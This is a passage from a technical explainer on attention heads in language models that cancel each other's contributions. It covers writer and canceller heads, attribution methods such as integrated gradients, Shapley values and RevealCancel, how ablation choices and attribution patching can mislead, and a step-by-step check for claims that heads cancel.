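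Heads that moved the answer towards that label by at least 5% of the total change are "writers", and those that moved it away by at least 5% are "cancellers". There were 54 writers and 27 cancellers across the six settings, counting a head twice if it qualified in both rule families.

Wang then set each group's outputs to zero on 500 new prompts. The shifts in the table are changes in the log probability of the correct label minus that of the other label.

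| Setting | Writers, cancellers | Shift without writers | Shift without cancellers | Shift without both | Accuracy before and after removing cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | 8, 6 | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% → 61.4% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | 9, 4 | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% → 60.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | 10, 4 | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% → 65.4% |
| Modular, 410M | 8, 3 | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% → 59.0% |
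| Modular, 1B | 8, 6 | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% → 58.2% |
| Modular, 1.4B | 11, 4 | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% → 59.8% |

Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the first row, the two groups have large effects that almost exactly cancel, so a researcher who removed all 14 heads together might conclude that they hardly matter.

The shifts are more convincing than the gains in accuracy. There are only two possible labels, so the models started not far above chance. When Wang replaced the cancellers' outputs with their averages instead of zero, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +7.4 points. Doing the same to the writers' outputs also raised accuracy, by 4 to 9 points in all three modular settings, even though it lowered the average preference for the correct label. This is possible because a few large shifts can dominate an average without changing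 many answers.

Most cancellers seem to respond to the content of the prompt. In 20 of the 27 cases, the numbers and labels accounted for more of the head's contribution than the punctuation and the opening token. Wang also shuffled the value vectors between positions for the strongest canceller in each setting, keeping its attention weights fixed. This removed 52% to 83% of its negative contribution.

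Cancellers can help on other tasks. Removing the smallest model's hierarchical cancellers raised the score of the correct answer on country capitals, but lowered it by 1.56 when the task was to give a word's opposite. A head is therefore a canceller relative to a given task, and it may oppose the right answer there as a side effect of something useful elsewhere. Copy suppression also fits this description. In 23 of the 27 cases, the canceller also had a writer in an earlier layer, which is consistent with it reacting to an earlier prediction but is only indirect evidence. Wang measured next-token scores and did not examine neurons.

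### Sharing one task between heads

Heads may also interfere with each other because each has only part of the information needed for an answer. Researchers have studied this in one-layer toy models with two heads and no MLP layer.

In one of these models, the answer depends on the current token and one earlier token. One head raises the answer that would be right if the earlier token were a particular common one. This guess is a default, like + in the subtraction model. If the earlier token is different, the other head cancels the guess by writing its negative.

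In another toy model, each text contains two numbers from 1 to 4 among irrelevant tokens, and each pair of numbers has its own answer. Each head attends to one number according to a fixed order of preference. Head 0 prefers 2, then 3, 4 and 1, while head 1 prefers 1, then 4, 3 and 2. For a text containing 3 and 4:

- Head 0 attends to 3. The text can't contain 2, so the possible pairs are 3 and 1, 3 and 3, and 3 and 4.
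- Head 1 attends to 4. The text can't contain 1, so the possible pairs are 4 and 2, 4 and 3, and 4 and 4.

Only the pair 3 and 4 is on both lists. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each head adds 1 to the score of every answer on its list and subtracts 1 from the others. The correct answer then gets 2, the four answers on only one list get 0, and the remaining five get −2. The heads add opposite amounts to the scores of the four answers that get 0, and this is how the model rules them out.

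A single head could also solve the task if its value vectors had at least four numbers. The toy models therefore show how interference between heads can be useful, but not that large models rely on it. The measurements in both cases were of answer scores.

### How common is it?

We can't estimate how often heads oppose each other from the examples so far, because researchers chose them for their strong effects. One-third of Wang's writers and cancellers are cancellers, but cancellers make up about 1% to 5% of all the heads in each model. Neither figure is a rate of opposition, because the first leaves out most heads and the second counts every untested head as if it opposed nothing. Fedorchenko and Alumäe similarly looked for the most opposite pair in a layer, and Janiak and colleagues focused on the head with the most interesting result.

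Some studies have tested every head in a model, but only on one task. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) measured how each of the more than 1,000 heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct affected the score of a word the model was told to avoid. Most had almost no effect, but a few strongly raised or lowered the score, by up to 4 points.

Dahiya and Blondin also tested every head at the stage of training when their models did worst. Replacing a head's output with one from another prompt improved the model's answer for 21 of 144 heads in the smallest model, 17 of 384 in the next and 22 of 128 in the largest. So between 4% and 17% of the heads in each model worked against the correct name. The proportion in a fully trained model could be quite different.

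Opposition can also be visible only when heads are tested as a group. *The Culture Within* (2026) studied how models use a cultural norm stated in the prompt. In Llama, stopping 16 selected heads from reading the norm changed the answer more than stopping all 128 heads in the same layers, which suggests that some of the other 112 push the opposite way.

Other surveys cover general text processing but don't separate the heads. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compares the direction of each layer's output with that of the residual stream it is added to. In Llama 3.1 70B, much of the first half tended to write against the stream, while the second half tended to reinforce it. This suggests that erasure is common, but the main results come from only ten maths problems. Csordás and colleagues also point out that the average direction can be misleading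 when a layer erases one thing and writes another. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applies the same measure to other models.

A head can also contribute little without opposing anything. Across 14 models, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could switch off more than 12% of heads on average while keeping accuracy on a broad knowledge test within 1% of the original. Their best method selected heads with small outputs. Heads that cancel each other can have large outputs, so the 12% figure doesn't measure cancellation.

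*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) comes closest to a general survey of cancellation between heads. For each model, it calculates a cancellation coefficient, which is the size of the heads' combined effect divided by the sum of the sizes of their separate effects. The coefficient resembles the ratio of net to gross contribution, but it measures how tokens influence the model's output, not what heads add to neurons.

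The paper compares each coefficient with the value for heads whose effects are perpendicular, because the coefficient can be low even if no heads oppose each other. For n perpendicular vectors of equal length, it is 1/√n, or 0.29 for 12 heads.

A survey of neurons would need a similar baseline. Suppose 12 heads make independent contributions to a neuron, all of similar size and equally likely to be positive or negative. The typical net contribution is then about 0.29 times the typical gross, so about 71% of the gross cancels by chance. A neuron in GPT-2 Small's last layer receives contributions from 144 heads, and the same calculation gives 92%. Heavy cancellation would therefore be evidence that the model had learned to make its heads oppose each other only if it exceeded this baseline. None of these surveys has measured cancellation for neurons.

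## What does a head's share say about its effect on the neuron's output?

A head's share is the amount the head adds to a neuron's pre-activation. The head's effect on the neuron's output also depends on the activation function and the neuron's other inputs. When heads cancel, two heads with equally large shares can have very different effects.

### Two heads that cancel

Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 5 from one head, −5 from another, and 1 from everything else, including its bias. For now, the normalisation scale stays fixed.

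| Heads present | Pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only the negative head | −4 | 0 |
| Only the positive head | 6 | 6 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

Removing the positive head lowers the output by 1, and removing the negative head raises it by 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, although the two separate effects add up to an increase of 4. The discrepancy comes from the second row, where ReLU replaces a pre-activation of −4 with zero.

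With shares fixed at 5 and −5, how much each head affects the output still depends on the remaining input. If the remaining input were 10, the neuron would stay on whichever heads were removed, and removing either head alone would change the output by exactly 5. If it were −1, the neuron would be off with both heads present. Removing the positive head would then do nothing, while removing the negative head would raise the output from 0 to 4.

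### Ways to divide the credit

Several methods divide a change in output among the inputs that caused it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which moves all the inputs in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values. Each input's credit is its total change multiplied by the average slope of the output with respect to that input along that line. The credits always add up to the total change in output.

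With a baseline of zero for both heads and the remaining input held at 1, the heads cancel at every point on the line from the baseline to the actual input. Halfway along, for example, they contribute 2.5 and −2.5. The pre-activation therefore stays at 1, where ReLU has a slope of 1, so the heads get credits of 5 and −5.

For a single neuron with activation function f, the method reduces to a short formula. If r is the remaining input and S is the heads' net contribution, a head with share c gets the credit

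c × (f(r + S) − f(r))/S

When S is zero, the fraction becomes the slope of f at r. Every head's share is multiplied by the same number, so the credits are proportional to the shares. If r is −1 in the example, that number is zero and neither head gets any credit, even though the negative head is keeping the neuron off.

The Shapley value instead adds the heads one at a time and averages each head's effect over all possible orders. The positive head raises the output from 1 to 6 if it comes first and from 0 to 1 if it comes second, so its credit is the average of 5 and 1, which is 3. The negative head lowers the output by 1 if it comes first and by 5 if it comes second, so its credit is −3.

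DeepLIFT, a method from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. Its simpler rule, Rescale, gives the same credits as the formula above. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, because Rescale can mislead when inputs cancel. RevealCancel puts the positive contributions in one group and the negative ones in another. It averages each group's effect with and without the other group:

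positive credit = ½[f(6) − f(1)] + ½[f(1) − f(−4)] = ½ × 5 + ½ × 1 = 3

The negative credit is −3, so with one head in each group the rule gives the Shapley values.

| Method | Positive head | Negative head | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the pre-activation | +5 | −5 | What the head adds before the activation function |
| Integrated gradients from zero | +5 | −5 | Effect on the output as all heads grow together |
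| Shapley value, RevealCancel | +3 | −3 | Average effect of adding the head with and without the other |
| Removing one head | −1 | +5 | Change in the output if only this head disappears |

The last row describes a removal, so its signs are reversed.

With more heads, RevealCancel and the Shapley value can differ. Suppose two heads supply the positive 5, one adding 3 and the other 2. RevealCancel still gives the positive group 3 and divides it in proportion to what each head adds, so the three heads get 1.8, 1.2 and −3. Their Shapley values are about 1.83, 1.33 and −3.17. The negative head's Shapley value is no longer −3, although neither that head nor the neuron has changed. As with gross contribution, the result depends on how a researcher groups the terms.

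### A difference inside a larger calculation

One of the examples from Shrikumar and colleagues uses a neuron that computes a difference, as in the subtraction model. A small network finds the smaller of two numbers as

min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y)

For x = 10 and y = 6, the neuron's output is 4 and the answer is 6. With zero as the baseline, integrated gradients gives the neuron's two inputs credits of 10 and −6. The network subtracts the neuron's output from x, so the final credits are 6 for y and 10 − 10 = 0 for x, even though replacing x with zero would change the answer from 6 to 0. RevealCancel gives the neuron's inputs credits of 7 and −3, so x and y each get a final credit of 3.

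RevealCancel isn't always better than Rescale. If a neuron is off because its inputs are only small, noisy fluctuations around the reference, Rescale gives them no credit, but RevealCancel may credit them for the effect they could have had without the inputs of opposite sign. In a network that classified simulated DNA sequences, using RevealCancel only in the last, fully connected layer gave less noisy results than using it in every layer.

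Some researchers try to settle the choice with axioms, which are properties that any fair division should have. Several sets of axioms lead to integrated gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each set fixes the type of method and the path in advance. One common axiom requires the same credits for any two networks that compute the same function. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, satisfies this axiom and DeepLIFT does not. The axiom is less helpful for heads, because heads are part of how a network implements its function, and two networks with different heads can compute the same function.

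It seems better to choose the method to suit the question. Removing one head at a time is the right way to predict the effect of losing that head. Shapley values are more useful for dividing a total among the heads, but a Shapley value of 3 does not mean that removing the head would change the output by 3.

### Should an ablated head give zero or its average?

Ablation replaces a head's output with something else, and whether the head looks important can depend on the replacement. Suppose the two heads add 5 and −5 to the neuron's input on every text. Replacing only the first head's output with zero changes the neuron's output by −1, and replacing only the second's changes it by +5. Replacing either head's output with its average over texts changes nothing, because the average equals the actual output.

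If constants like these come from the heads' value biases, zero ablation can also give different results for equivalent models. Moving each head's constant into the attention layer's output bias wouldn't change the model's output on any text. The two constants would still cancel at the neuron, but setting either head to zero would now have no effect, whereas before the move doing so changed the neuron's output by −1 or +5. Average ablation gives the same result in both models.

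Average ablation still detects cancellation when the size of the canceling contributions varies between texts. Suppose two heads add 8 and −8 to the neuron's input on half of the texts and 2 and −2 on the other half. They cancel on every text, and the rest of the input is 1, so the neuron's output is always 1. The heads' average contributions are 5 and −5. On a text where they add 8 and −8, replacing the positive head's contribution with its average changes the input to 5 − 8 + 1 = −2, which turns the neuron off. Replacing the negative head's contribution instead changes the input to 8 − 5 + 1 = 4.

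A third option is to replace the head's output with its output on a different text. This keeps the output realistic, but the result depends on which text the researcher chooses.

The choice of replacement may matter less for components that contribute strongly to a prediction. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a 12-layer model with GPT-2 Small's design and removed the components that contributed most to the predicted token. The proportion of predictions that changed differed by at most seven percentage points between the three replacements. But Oskin selected components with large positive contributions to one token, so the results provide little evidence about constant offsets that cancel.

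### When a positive share lowers the output

A head with a positive share can lower a neuron's output with GELU, but never with ReLU. As Oskin notes, GELU has its minimum at an input of about −0.75 and rises on both sides. If a head adds 1.25 to a pre-activation that would otherwise be −2, the pre-activation becomes −0.75 and the output falls from about −0.05 to −0.17. Integrated gradients therefore gives the head a credit of about −0.12 for a share of +1.25.

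GELU's dip below zero is shallow, reaching only about −0.17. A head that pushes a neuron from clearly off to clearly on still raises the output. But for a neuron that stays off, the sign of a head's share doesn't show whether the head raises or lowers the output.

The activation function also affects how well a neuron's weights predict what activates it. Oskin used the weights to predict the eight tokens that activate each neuron most. In the GELU model, the predictions recovered 58.9% of these tokens, 37 times the rate expected by chance. For longer lists of tokens, the agreement eventually fell below chance. In otherwise similar models with a sigmoid or softplus activation function, whose output always rises with the input, the agreement stayed high along the whole list. These neurons are never fully off, though, so changing one affects every text.

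### How cancellation misleads fast estimates

Measuring each head's effect on the model's final output normally takes one forward pass per head. Researchers therefore often estimate these effects with attribution patching, which multiplies the change in each component's output by the gradient of the final score with respect to that output. One set of gradients is enough for all components.

At the neuron in the example, the slope is 1, so the estimated effects of removing the heads are −5 and +5. The first estimate is five times too large, and the second is correct. If the remaining input were −1, the slope would be zero, so the estimated effect of removing the negative head would also be zero, although the actual effect would be +4.

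Estimates can also miss important components when effects cancel between routes. A component can affect the final score directly, and indirectly by changing what later layers do. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) show in *AtP* that when these effects have opposite signs, the estimated total can be close to zero even for an important component. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the indirect effect is estimated as −9.9, a 10% error, the estimated total is only 0.1.

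Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a model with 12 layers, suppose the indirect effect passes through a single later layer:

- Dropping that layer leaves the direct effect, so the estimate is 10.
- Dropping the component's own layer gives 0.
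- Dropping any of the other ten layers leaves the estimate at 0.1.

The score is (10 + 0 + 10 × 0.1)/11 = 1, so the component no longer looks negligible. The score matches the true total here only by coincidence.

Kramár and colleagues tested this on neurons in Pythia-12B. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst-missed neurons. Two of these neurons had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, so indirect effects cancelled most of each direct effect. A third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between its indirect routes. Among all neurons with a direct effect, the median ratio of direct to total effect was 0.77.

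To check for components that the estimates still miss, they remove random groups of components and compare the average result with and without each component. In the two-head example, if each head is absent half the time, the average output is 3.5 with the positive head and 0.5 without it, so removing that head changes the output by −3 on average. Removing the negative head changes it by +3 on average. These changes are the heads' Shapley values with the signs reversed.

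### Better estimates, and what they estimate

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) attributes most of the error to how the rest of the network responds, rather than to the activation function at the component itself. Zhang and Wang correct the estimate using curvature, which is how fast the slope changes along the way. They can also divide the change into small steps and correct each one.

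| Model and task | Error without correction | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Alice and Bob sentences | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, Alice and Bob sentences | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, Alice and Bob sentences | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |

The errors are averaged over the five components with the largest true effects and given as a percentage of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, attribution patching had underestimated one head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, although its true effect ranked 7th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

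The Pythia-410M row shows that a single correction can make the estimate worse when the change is large. It also wouldn't help with the ReLU neuron in the example, because ReLU has no curvature on either side of zero. Taking five steps from 1 down to −4 gives the correct effect of −1, because the slope is 1 for the first step and 0 for the others (counting the slope at exactly zero as 0).

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) measure a sample of components exactly, then shift the estimates for all the other components by the sample's median error. They do this because many of the errors on a single prompt have the same sign. For neurons in Gemma 2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to check only the largest estimates.

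*RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients in attribution patching with other rules for passing credit backwards. Its estimates track the measured effects more closely than those from attribution patching, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs.

Plain attribution patching can work well in one model and fail in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tests it on two models that control robots. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.946 in one and 0.089 in the other.

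Even a perfect estimate of the effect of removing each component alone would miss some important components. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a single head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Removing the attention score for either of the first two tokens shifts all the attention to the other, so the head's output stays at 1. Removing both scores lowers the output to 0.

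Gradients don't reveal the importance of these scores either. Raising the first score increases the first token's weight and reduces the second token's by the same amount. The two tokens have equal values, so these effects cancel. Edin and colleagues therefore calculate the softmax gradient as if attention were spread more evenly, which approximates removing several scores at once. Combined with two other changes, this gave the best results on a standard benchmark for finding the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour.

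Zhang and Wang found the same method less accurate than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. This is compatible with Edin and colleagues' result, because Zhang and Wang measured the effects of removing one component at a time, while Edin and colleagues aim to predict the effect of removing several together.

### Do signed shares predict removals in a real model?

Oskin also measured cancellation among contributions to the predicted token's score, treating each neuron and each number in a head's output as a separate component. When components were added from the largest positive contribution down, a median of 53 reached 90% of the net total. Reaching 90% of the gross total took 23,971 components, about half of the model. At a neuron's input, the corresponding counts were about a dozen for the net total and many thousands for the gross.

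A small signed count can leave out an important head. In the two-head example, the neuron's total input is 1 and the positive head adds 5, so the count reaches 90% of the total with one source and stops before it gets to the negative head. Yet removing the negative head has the larger effect on the neuron's output.

The large gross totals are not strong evidence of learned opposition either. The opposing contributions to the predicted token added up to about 20 times the net, so the net was about 2% of the gross. If 46,080 components made independent contributions of similar size, they would typically cancel even more, leaving a net of about 0.5% of the gross.

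Removing components is more informative. Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 components that contributed most to the predicted token. The token's score fell by only 42% to 50% of their summed contributions, because the remaining components behaved differently without them. In another test, on the inputs to individual components, removing a component's identified sources cut its activation by about two-thirds, while removing the same number of random sources left it unchanged. Signed contributions therefore identify sources that matter, but they do not exactly predict the effect of removing them.

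Many contributions can also be removed together with little effect, like the two heads in the example. For most predictions, Oskin found a small set of components (median size eight) that still gave the same token when everything else at that position was set to zero. The search uses the model's answer, so it can't predict in advance which components will be enough.

For a whole MLP layer, Chen and colleagues combine a component's shares across all neurons into a score by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, so positive and negative shares both add to the score. In Pythia models, this score predicted the effect of removing the component.

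### How to check a claim that heads cancel

A researcher who wants to know whether heads cancel at a neuron, and whether this matters for its output, can proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on a text and record the neuron's pre-activation, its output, the attention weights and the normalisation scales. Calculate the signed share of every head, the current token, the position, every earlier MLP layer and every bias. For a gated neuron, do this for both weighted sums.
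2. Add up all the shares. The total should equal the recorded pre-activation apart from rounding error. A larger gap may mean that a bias, a gain or a normalisation step is missing.
3. Report the heads' net and gross contributions, and state the grouping and the baseline. In the two-head example, the net is 0 and the gross is 10. Compare the ratio with what independent contributions would give for the same number of heads.
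4. Subtract heads' shares from the pre-activation, singly and in groups, and apply the activation function to what remains. Repeat this with each head's average share in place of zero.
5. Remove the most important heads and groups from the model itself, and let it recompute attention and normalisation. Compare the neuron's new output with the prediction from step 4.

Step 4 needs no further forward passes once the average shares are known. The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 Small have only 4,096 possible combinations, so a researcher can test them all. Testing heads both alone and in groups matters because two heads that duplicate each other can each look unimportant when tested alone, and two that cancel can look unimportant when tested together, as some of Wang's writers and cancellers did.

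If the removed heads are in earlier layers, the result of step 5 also includes changes in what later heads attend to. A researcher can measure the effect of these changes by comparing a run with frozen attention weights to one that recomputes them.

A result for one kind of change may not hold for another. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), freezing attention preserved 90% of the effect of replacing a whole hidden state with one from another prompt. But when only directions chosen by training were replaced, the effects outside the intended route passed largely through attention weights.
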